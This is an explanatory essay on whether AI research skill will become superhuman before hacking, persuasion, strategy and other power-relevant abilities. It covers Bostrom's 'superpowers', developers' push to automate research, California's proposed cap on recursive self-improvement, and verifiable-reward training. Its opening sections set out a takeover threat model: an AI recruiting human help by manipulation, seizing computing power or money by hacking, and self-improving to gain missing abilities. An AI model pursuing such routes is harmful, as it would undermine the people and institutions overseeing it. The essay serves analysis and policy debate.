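# Why AI research skill may become superhuman before other power-relevant capabilities

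## What does it mean for AI research skill to come first?

The hypothesis of a research-first order is that AI systems will become better than the best human specialists at AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems, before they do so at hacking, persuasion, strategy, laboratory science or ordinary paid work. Writers on the subject compare AI research with these other skills because someone could use each of them to gain influence over people, institutions or resources.

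Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", which *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) cites as an early example of the idea that AI could improve AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies building the most capable general-purpose systems now aim to automate their own research.

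### Bostrom's six superpowers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers what a machine far more intelligent than people could do. He thought a single intelligence score would be useless here, since nobody would know what to expect of a machine with an IQ of 6,455. Instead, he listed six strategically important tasks and called sufficiently great ability at any one of them a "superpower".

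| Superpower | Skills involved | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting human help, swaying organisations and states |
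| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power, money or infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Building military force or surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that people pay for | Earning money to buy influence and resources |

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that he counts a system as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. By that definition, at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, and a program that only argues better than the best living lawyer does not qualify. Claims about which skill comes first usually compare AI with the best human specialists, which is a lower bar, so Bostrom's list of superpowers is more useful for them than his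 definition.

Bostrom singled out intelligence amplification because a system good enough at it can acquire the other five capabilities. Once a program is better at designing AI systems than its human programmers, it can improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next (recursive self-improvement). The resulting system can then develop whatever abilities it still lacks. For example, a program with no social skills could design a component that has them, or train a successor that does. Bostrom thought there were other routes too, such as a system with superb strategic skill but mediocre programming skill getting human researchers to choose it as the project to improve. Unlike intelligence amplification, that route still needs people to do the AI research.

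This bootstrapping claim doesn't establish when AI research skill will arrive, because a skill that can be used to gain all the others could still come last. Bostrom came closer to a claim about order when he suggested that an early self-improving system might for a while resemble a stereotypical nerd, strong at computer science and weak at politics, since skill at improving AI is presumably close to skill at mathematics, programming and engineering. He warned against expecting that profile to last. He was also unsure whether such a lopsided system could exist for any significant time, because building a machine with even one superpower looked to him "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. If he was right, all six superpowers would arrive close together and their order would matter much less.

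*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from December 2018, criticizes Bostrom for shifting between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most cognitive tasks that people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. It objects that an AI could become skilled at building AI without gaining every other skill. The distinction also affects the order in which skills become superhuman. If intelligence is one quantity, every skill rises with it, and the order depends only on how demanding each skill is. If it is a bundle of fairly separate abilities, each can become superhuman at a different time for its own reasons, such as how much training a developer devotes to it. Most arguments that research skill comes first assume much of this second picture, though the bootstrapping claim fits better with the first.

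### What AI research consists of

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into the stages of a project: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and preparing data), running them, and analysing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from the developer of the Claude models, divides the work more coarsely into engineering and research, and also distinguishes levels of responsibility. A new employee carries out a task that someone else has specified. A more experienced one receives a goal and finds the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

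It is easier to judge whether AI research skill will come first if we split it into four parts: coding, research engineering, research taste and directing whole projects. To see what each involves, suppose a team wants to train a language model on long documents with less compute, and someone proposes sparse attention. Standard attention compares every token (a word or a piece of one) with every other, so a document of *n* tokens needs roughly *n*² comparisons. A sparse version compares each token with only *k* others, which takes about *nk* comparisons. With *n* = 32,000 and *k* = 1,000, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 32.

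Coding means turning that idea into a working program. Someone replaces one function with another, loads the existing model into the new code, and writes tests to confirm that the new function gives the same answers as the old one when *k* equals *n*. One of the eight researchers Owen interviewed had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

Research engineering includes coding and all the other work needed to get a trustworthy result once the goal is set. A 32-fold cut in comparisons does not make the program 32 times faster, because graphics chips handle regular blocks of arithmetic much better than scattered ones. An engineer has to write a specialised low-level routine, known as a kernel, to turn the cut in comparisons into a shorter running time. Engineers then have to distribute the run across many machines, watch it for signs of failure, and work out the cause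 of any crash.

AI systems have already done very well at parts of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that two early models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each beat all nine human experts on a kernel problem in its RE-Bench tests. It cautioned that the tests were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic calls the recent result superhuman, which seems roughly fair for optimising steps inside a clearly defined experiment, although the human figure covers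 only one working day and we don't know what the best specialist would reach in a month.

Research taste is judgement about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, and in the example it is needed before anyone writes code. Suppose attention accounts for a quarter of the cost of training. Cutting it by a factor of 32 then saves 0.25 × (1 − 1/32), or about 24% of the total, and even eliminating it would save only 25%. A researcher with good taste does this calculation first and asks whether the loss in quality could outweigh the saving. Later judgements are harder. If a small test model comes out slightly worse, the difference might be noise, or it might be a defect that grows with size. One of Owen's interviewees observed that some training methods which now work at very large scale never worked on small models, so a small test can lead researchers to reject a good idea.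 Another said delegating is difficult because when an AI agent reports that a new architecture failed, researchers can't tell from the report alone whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake.

Direction is the same kind of judgement applied to the whole effort. It includes deciding whether the team should spend this quarter cutting training costs or improving its data, how much of the company's computing budget the project deserves, and when to abandon it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, suggests that better research directions, prioritisation and experimental design could yield significantly more insight from the same limited computing power.

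The parts of AI research take very different amounts of time. Owen's interviewees described creating hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, while coding and debugging filled much of their working time. Engineering remained central even for senior researchers. An AI system could therefore do the work that takes up most of the hours in AI research and still lack the skill in choosing hypotheses and planning that makes this work worthwhile.

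Whether such a system would count as superhuman at AI research depends on how far strength in one part of research can make up for weakness in another. If every part is indispensable, the system becomes superhuman only when the slowest part to improve is good enough. If a thousand fast experiments can make up for mediocre judgement about which ones to run, the system could surpass the best human teams while its judgement still lags behind. Anthropic leans towards the second view, arguing that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This argument has some merit, but experiments use computing power, which limits how far running more of them can make up for poor judgement.

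### The strong claim and two weaker ones

Let *T*(*k*) be the date on which AI systems first pass the best human specialists at capability *k*, and let *R* stand for AI research as a whole. The strong research-first claim is

*T*(*R*) < *T*(*k*) for every other power-relevant capability *k*.

Equivalently, *T*(*R*) comes before the earliest of the other dates. The inequality has no minimum gap, so a lead of one week satisfies it, although a week would hardly matter in practice. The dates refer to what systems can do, whether or not anyone has used them.

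AI research is itself a paid job, so by definition AI systems cannot surpass people at all paid work before they surpass them at AI research. A more useful comparison is with the typical occupation, where AI systems could surpass people either before or after they do so at AI research.

A weaker claim is that only coding comes first, so *T*(coding) precedes the dates for persuasion, hacking and the rest, while *T*(*R*) could fall any time after *T*(coding). Evidence from coding agents supports this claim directly. It supports the strong claim only when combined with an argument that taste and direction will follow soon, or that they matter less than researchers think. The AI Futures Project forecasts separate milestones for an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

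AI research could also come before most of the other capabilities but not all of them; hacking, for example, might come earlier. This weaker claim is much more probable than the strong claim that AI research comes before all of them. If AI research had an 80% chance of coming before each of five other capabilities, and the five comparisons were independent, its chance of coming before all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The comparisons are not independent, because an early date for AI research helps in all of them, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it cannot exceed 80%. Someone can therefore consistently expect AI research to come before each of the other capabilities and still think the strong claim is probably false.

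### How the order depends on the bar

"Superhuman" can mean better than the median professional, better than the best specialist, or better than a whole team that costs the same. The choice of bar can change which skill becomes superhuman first, even if the AI systems are the same. The invented numbers below show how. Each skill has its own scale, and AI systems start at the given score and gain a fixed number of points a year. The number of years to reach a bar is the distance to it divided by the yearly gain.

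| Skill | AI score now | Gain per year | Median professional | Best specialist | Team at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 40 | 10 | 50: year 1 | 90: year 5 | 95: year 5.5 |
| Hacking | 30 | 15 | 60: year 2 | 90: year 4 | 120: year 6 |
| AI research | 10 | 20 | 70: year 3 | 100: year 4.5 | 110: year 5 |

AI research, for instance, reaches the level of the best specialist in (100 − 10) / 20 = 4.5 years. Persuasion comes first if the bar is the median professional, hacking if it is the best specialist, and AI research if it is the team. A higher bar favours AI research in this example because it starts lowest and climbs fastest. A higher bar would count against it if it started high and climbed slowly. The order also depends on the gap between an average practitioner and the best one, and there is no reason to expect that gap to be the same in every field.

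The equal-cost bar takes price into account, unlike the other two. METR noted that model-generated text is very cheap relative to human labour, so a user could buy many attempts for the price of a team of specialists. Those attempts are worth most when a program can pick out the best one, as it can when the task is to write a faster kernel. They are worth less when each attempt needs a large training run, because the computing bill is then the same whoever designed the experiment.

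The comparison also depends on whether the human specialists may use AI. If they may, the standard rises whenever the tools improve, and a system that clearly beats an unaided expert might for some time do worse than the same expert with a good AI assistant.

### Why the order matters

Persuasion and hacking work by affecting other people or their machines, so superhuman skill at either would tend to leave traces outside the company that built the AI, such as compromised systems, a rush of security fixes, or people who changed their minds. AI research skill can be used inside a developer's own data centres, and the first public sign of it might be an unexpectedly good next model. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".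 Chan and colleagues want companies to track measures such as researcher headcount and how they divide their computing power, and want governments to set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures.

The order also affects who gets to use the first superhuman skill. A developer can use AI research skill itself before selling it to anybody. Chan and colleagues warn that if the developer then needs far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Those people would also have some influence over which capabilities come next. In one of the paper's examples, AI forecasting could help predict when and how someone might attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Defenders are better off at any given level of threat if automated research produces good forecasting before it produces help with making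 these weapons.

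## Are AI developers aiming at AI research first?

One reason to expect AI research skill to become superhuman first is that the companies building AI want it to. They choose which tasks to train their models on and how much computing power each kind of training gets. If they favour AI research over persuasion or laboratory science, that skill should improve faster. There is now fairly good evidence that the largest developers are trying to automate their own research, but it is much less clear that the skill they prioritise will become superhuman before the others.

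### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI has been the most explicit about this aim. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a date of September 2026 for AI that does research at the level of an intern and March 2028 for AI that does more advanced research, The Information reported. By March 2026 the company was calling a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

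On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. The company uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning is only a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. OpenAI says the researcher planned for 2028 will also work under human supervision, so the company could meet that goal without a system that surpasses the best human researchers.

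Anthropic has no comparable deadline. In its June 2026 report, it said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that designs its own successor. It added that this outcome was not inevitable and that slowing down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. The report is good evidence of what the company is doing, but it isn't really a plan to make AI research superhuman first.

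Google's leaders began to talk in similar terms in October 2026. Co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was starting to enter recursive self-improvement (RSI), with researchers and Gemini models working side by side on the next Gemini, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, now has someone in charge of self-improvement work, although its own safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant end-to-end speedup of AI research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in an interview summarised in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. But he also said that AI agents were already helping researchers in various parts of model development, so the two men don't really contradict each other.

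### Why they chose it

AI developers can earn money from coding agents, which they also need for their own research. A bank or a games studio will pay for an agent that writes good code whether or not it ever contributes to AI research. The amount of code being written suggests that demand is large. Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. Commits don't measure revenue or quality, but it would be odd for AI companies to ignore a market growing that fast. However, this demand gives developers much less reason to improve research taste than to improve coding and some of research engineering.

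An AI developer is also the first user of its own agents. When one of its engineers corrects an agent's work on a task, the company can study both the task and the correction without negotiating access to another business. The engineer is often among the best in the world at that work. Anthropic tracks how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task. OpenAI sorts its researchers' sessions by difficulty and counts how often a human had to step in. To learn nearly as much while training a model in laboratory biology, a company would need benches, samples and probably an outside partner.

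The companies use their own tools heavily. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices the company charges outside developers, and the 10% who used the most were each using more than $7,000. Usage was growing faster among researchers than in OpenAI's other teams. OpenAI's actual costs could be much lower, but it could otherwise have used this computing power to serve customers or train models. Google's product teams also use its models. Pichai told investors that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams shipped 35% more code with Argon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

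The potential lead over rivals may matter more than either of these. Suppose automation lets one company do research 1.5 times as fast as an otherwise equal competitor. After a year, it has done 18 months' worth of work and is six months ahead. If its better models then speed up research further, the lead grows faster. Investors appear to find this argument persuasive. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Recursive Superintelligence, founded by Richard Socher, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. Sekhon also conceded that today's revenue cannot justify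 that spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

OpenAI gives more public-spirited reasons, saying that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone and that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. It adds that these are reasons to develop useful automated research, not to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. However much weight one gives these motives, they too favour training AI systems to do AI research.

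### Does the skill that developers choose arrive first?

More effort makes a skill improve faster, but persuasion could still become superhuman before AI research if it started much closer to the bar.

A skill can also improve without anyone aiming at it. Anthropic's security testers reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws, and that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes this finding and compares it with a scenario published a year earlier, in which a model trained to code also becomes a good hacker. This is a serious problem for the argument from developers' intent. If training for AI research also improves hacking, hacking could become superhuman first even though nobody made it the priority.

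So the companies' goals are better evidence that AI research skill will become superhuman early than that it will do so first. The case that it will come before another skill is strongest when that skill gets little training of its own and improves little from training in code.

### Would broad automation pay better?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research will be the most lucrative use of AI. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in March 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, they argue that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth. Output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year, and they put the total, including public R&D, at about 0.4 points. The country also spends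 about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

Firms don't capture most of the benefit of their research, because much of it goes to competitors and customers. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to profit more from agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office work than from models that narrowly assist researchers. If developers prioritized profit, they would put more of their training effort into ordinary paid work, which might well be automated before AI research.

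These figures are a good reason to doubt that R&D in general will be the main source of AI's economic value. They are weaker evidence about what an AI company will train for. A developer that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it in every model it sells, so it probably captures more of the benefit than a typical firm doing research. It also needs better models to automate office work. Automating AI research could be the quickest way to get them, and if so, the larger market for ordinary labour is a reason to automate research first.

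The obvious reply to Erdil and Barnett is that a company can pursue both aims, and coding agents show that one product can serve both. But the two aims still compete for chips. Pichai said that the whole industry was short of computing power, and that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that frontier AI development could have more of it. This is fairly direct evidence that Google put better models ahead of immediate sales. It is weaker evidence that Google prioritizes automated research in particular, because "frontier AI development" covers all the work of building advanced models, including training them to do office work.

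Erdil and Barnett reject the research-first order based on a separate argument about difficulty. They think AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over R&D, because a researcher's job requires much more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists could be done by reasoning alone. The most important task on the list was following safety procedures with toxic materials.

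That example is a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely at a computer, without handling tissue samples. AI research does require some of the other abilities on the list, such as coordinating with human colleagues and keeping a complex project on course for months. The argument is much stronger against the claim that AI will automate all of science first than against the claim that it will automate AI research first.

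Erdil and Barnett also question how much a company would gain by automating its research. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if good ideas can't substitute for experiments, adding more automated researchers soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and say that a value this low would stop software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

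A simple calculation shows why. Let *L* be research labour and *C* computing power, each equal to 1 today. A standard production function with equal weights on the two inputs gives research output as

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.7 − 1)/0.7 ≈ −0.43.

Because ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks toward zero as *L* grows. With *C* fixed at 1, output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is about 5. An unlimited supply of free researchers would therefore make research only five times as productive until the company got more chips. Nobody knows whether the manufacturing figure applies to AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge. But even a fivefold gain would be an enormous advantage over a rival, so such a limit leaves the competitive motive largely intact.

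### Which companies were acting on it?

In late 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that most developers were acting on their talk about self-improvement. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) gave what it called a quick assessment of five companies and found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had built a coding agent, Codex, but had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its Sora video app and shopping features. Google DeepMind still emphasised fundamental research and had always invested in its developers' productivity. FutureSearch thought xAI and Meta were mostly building AI companions and features for their social networks.

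The assessment relied largely on public products, which show little about what a company does internally. It matched FutureSearch's earlier prediction that commercial success might distract developers from building AI for their own use. FutureSearch called the assessment only light evidence.

OpenAI has changed the most since then. It declared the intern goal met and hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, as Axios reported. Google has moved in the same direction. Its executives told investors to expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The claim that only Anthropic prioritizes internal research is out of date.

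In April 2026, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031 and said that commercial distractions still seemed very real. That looks like a small change given how much had happened, though the revision came five months before OpenAI's September announcement.

### What would change the order

Developers could also decide to slow down, or governments could make them. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change which company was in front. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

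Whether a slowdown changes the order depends on how evenly it falls. Let δ(*k*) be the delay that a policy adds to capability *k*. AI research, *R*, stays ahead of *k* only if

δ(*R*) − δ(*k*) < *T*(*k*) − *T*(*R*).

The right-hand side is the lead that AI research would have had without the policy. Slowing all frontier development delays every capability, and if the delays are similar, the order stays the same. A limit aimed at automated research can change the order. For example, AI research might have come six months before persuasion without the limit. If the limit delays research by a year but persuasion by only three months, persuasion comes first.

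California has proposed a limit of the second kind. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would restrict how much computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

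Under the proposal, the state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page calling for an immediate cap, quotes the state's report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

If California did use the power, companies would probably move the chips to other work. Something similar has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Under a cap on automated research, a company could use the spare chips to serve customers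 or to train models for office work, which might lead those other skills to develop sooner.

A cap might still affect the order less than its supporters or critics expect. It would limit the use of AI for AI research, whereas the research-first claim is about what AI systems can do. A developer could keep training its models to write better code for paying customers, and much of that skill would carry over to research engineering. The cap would mainly slow recursive self-improvement, which could greatly affect how quickly AI research skill goes from roughly human level to clearly superhuman.

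None of the November recommendations had become law by the start of December 2026. Newsom planned an executive order to let state agencies prepare for the new rules before they passed, and State Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December, then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. So Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, expected lawmakers to leave AI regulation until January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

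Becerra has called Newsom's report a starting point. His list of what he wanted in law included safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI altogether, according to iXBT. Wiblin, who supports the California plan, thinks any measure to delay recursive self-improvement has to be in place within nine months.

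## Why do skills that can be checked automatically improve faster?

Even if developers divided their effort evenly among all skills, coding and much of research engineering would probably improve faster than persuasion or strategy. A program can often check within seconds whether code works, and AI developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method that needs such checks. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called this method the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

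### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method on a model called R1-Zero. They started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Each training step then went as follows:

1. The training system picked 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. The model attempted each question 16 times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differed.
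3. A simple program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with an answer key, and in coding it ran the model's program against a set of tests. Attempts also earned credit for following the required layout.
4. The training algorithm adjusted the model to make the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts, and nobody had to read any of them.

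The fourth step compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt *i* gets the score *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage makes every word of an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them all less likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about 1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so the method reinforces a rare success more than a common one. The method is crude because it gives an attempt that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning the same credit as one that reasons well, but it works because good reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

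### When every attempt gets the same score

If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is

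1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With 16 attempts, this probability is almost 100% when the model succeeds half the time, about 15% when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 1.6% when it succeeds once in a thousand. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of waste in the training of a small model. Groups where every attempt failed were most common early on, and groups where every attempt succeeded became more common as the model improved.

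An automatic check is therefore not enough, because the model must also succeed sometimes. This is a problem for long research projects. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a two-month project would need about a thousand expensive attempts to succeed once. Developers can set shorter tasks or give help instead. Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints for questions that the first model always failed. They found that the hints had to be modest, because a model that succeeds only when a hint supplies the key step may learn little it can use without one.

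### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general prediction. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
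- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: the score can rank solutions, rather than only passing or failing them.

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) similarly argues that an AI system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Karpathy expects skills that meet these conditions to improve rapidly, possibly beyond the best experts, while creative and strategic work lags. Wei's list leaves the first condition implicit. Debugging meets it because a model can try to fix the same bug a thousand times, but running an election campaign does not, because a past election can't be rerun.

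The following ratings of five kinds of work are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Work | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Partly: tests miss things | Partly: share of tests passed |
| Speeding up training code | Yes | Yes for short runs | Yes, given enough chips | Mostly | Yes: running time |
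| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | No: valid or invalid |
| Persuading a stranger | Partly | No: minutes or longer | Poor: needs many people | No | Yes: change in stated opinion |
| Planning an election campaign | No | No: months | No | No | Partly: share of the vote |

A bug fix is easy to check automatically because people can write the tests before the AI starts work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark built from real bug reports, in which certain tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing tests or an answer key in advance. A task's place in the table can therefore change if a developer pays for that work.

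The speed of checking matters even within coding. DeepSeek's R1 model did better than about 96% of human competitors on the programming-contest site Codeforces, where tests run quickly. But R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model. Guo and colleagues attribute this to slow tests, which had kept them from using reinforcement learning on a large scale for software engineering tasks.

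Wei's own evidence for the law is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks which are hard to verify would have difficulty becoming popular. If so, we can't learn much from popular benchmarks about how quickly AI improves at tasks that are hard to verify. The word "proportional" in the law is also best read loosely, since nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability.

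### What a slow check costs

Suppose a developer wants to score 10,000 attempts. If each test takes ten seconds on a machine that rents for $0.10 an hour, the job takes 28 machine-hours and costs about $2.80. A thousand machines would finish it in under two minutes. If each attempt is instead a ten-minute conversation with someone who earns $20 an hour, the job takes 1,667 hours of people's time and costs about $33,000, or 12,000 times as much.

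That ratio overstates the difference in total cost, because the developer also pays for the computing power to generate the attempts. If each attempt cost ten cents to generate, both bills would rise by $1,000 and the second would be only 34 times the first. Even R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $18 million to score by conversation, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Delay and noise are probably bigger obstacles than wages. The model can't start its next training step until the current conversations are scored, so 10,400 steps of ten-minute conversations would take at least 72 days, even with 512 people always ready to talk. One conversation is also a noisy measure of how persuasive an attempt was, because another person might have reacted differently. A developer could have another AI play the stranger, but the score would then measure how well the model persuades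 an AI.

### Mathematics as a test of the argument

Rapid progress in coding doesn't show that automatic checking is the cause, because companies also have strong commercial reasons to train models to code. Mathematics is a better test because few customers pay for answers to competition problems, but the answers are very easy to check. Verifier's law therefore predicts fast progress there too.

R1-Zero's training provides fairly direct evidence. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a US competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Better pretraining can't explain the gain, because it came within a single training run that rewarded only correct answers and the right layout.

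DeepSeek's later training of R1 shows how narrow the effect can be. One stage that focused on reasoning raised an intermediate version's score on the same examination from 59% to 74%. Its score on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to general requests, fell slightly, from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added rewards for helpfulness, and the ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. So softer skills can also improve quickly when they are rewarded directly, at least as judged by another model.

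AI has also improved quickly at much harder mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

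These two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so errors in the problems may have caused some of the early failures. Models also gained from better pretraining and more computing power over those 14 months. The rise is therefore consistent with verifier's law, but it doesn't show how much automatic checking contributed. Solving a problem that someone else has posed also requires much less research taste than choosing which problem to work on.

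### Checking during the work

An automatic check also helps after training has finished. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares software tasks by their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes half the time. It estimates that in early 2026 the time horizon was around 20 times longer for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for METR's standard set of tasks. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. The estimate is his own judgement, based on his trials and a few demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

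The essay's explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and revise its work until they pass. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Redwood Research thinks there is a large gap between tasks an AI can check for itself and tasks only its trainers can check, and a much smaller gap between tasks only its trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that is right, much of the advantage in coding comes from checking during the work, an important factor that verifier's law misses because it is about training.

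A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that AIs also do well on these projects because the work is easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole. The commenter thinks this matters more than training for the longest tasks. If so, AIs might make slow progress on a research problem that can't be divided this way, even if a program could score the answer.

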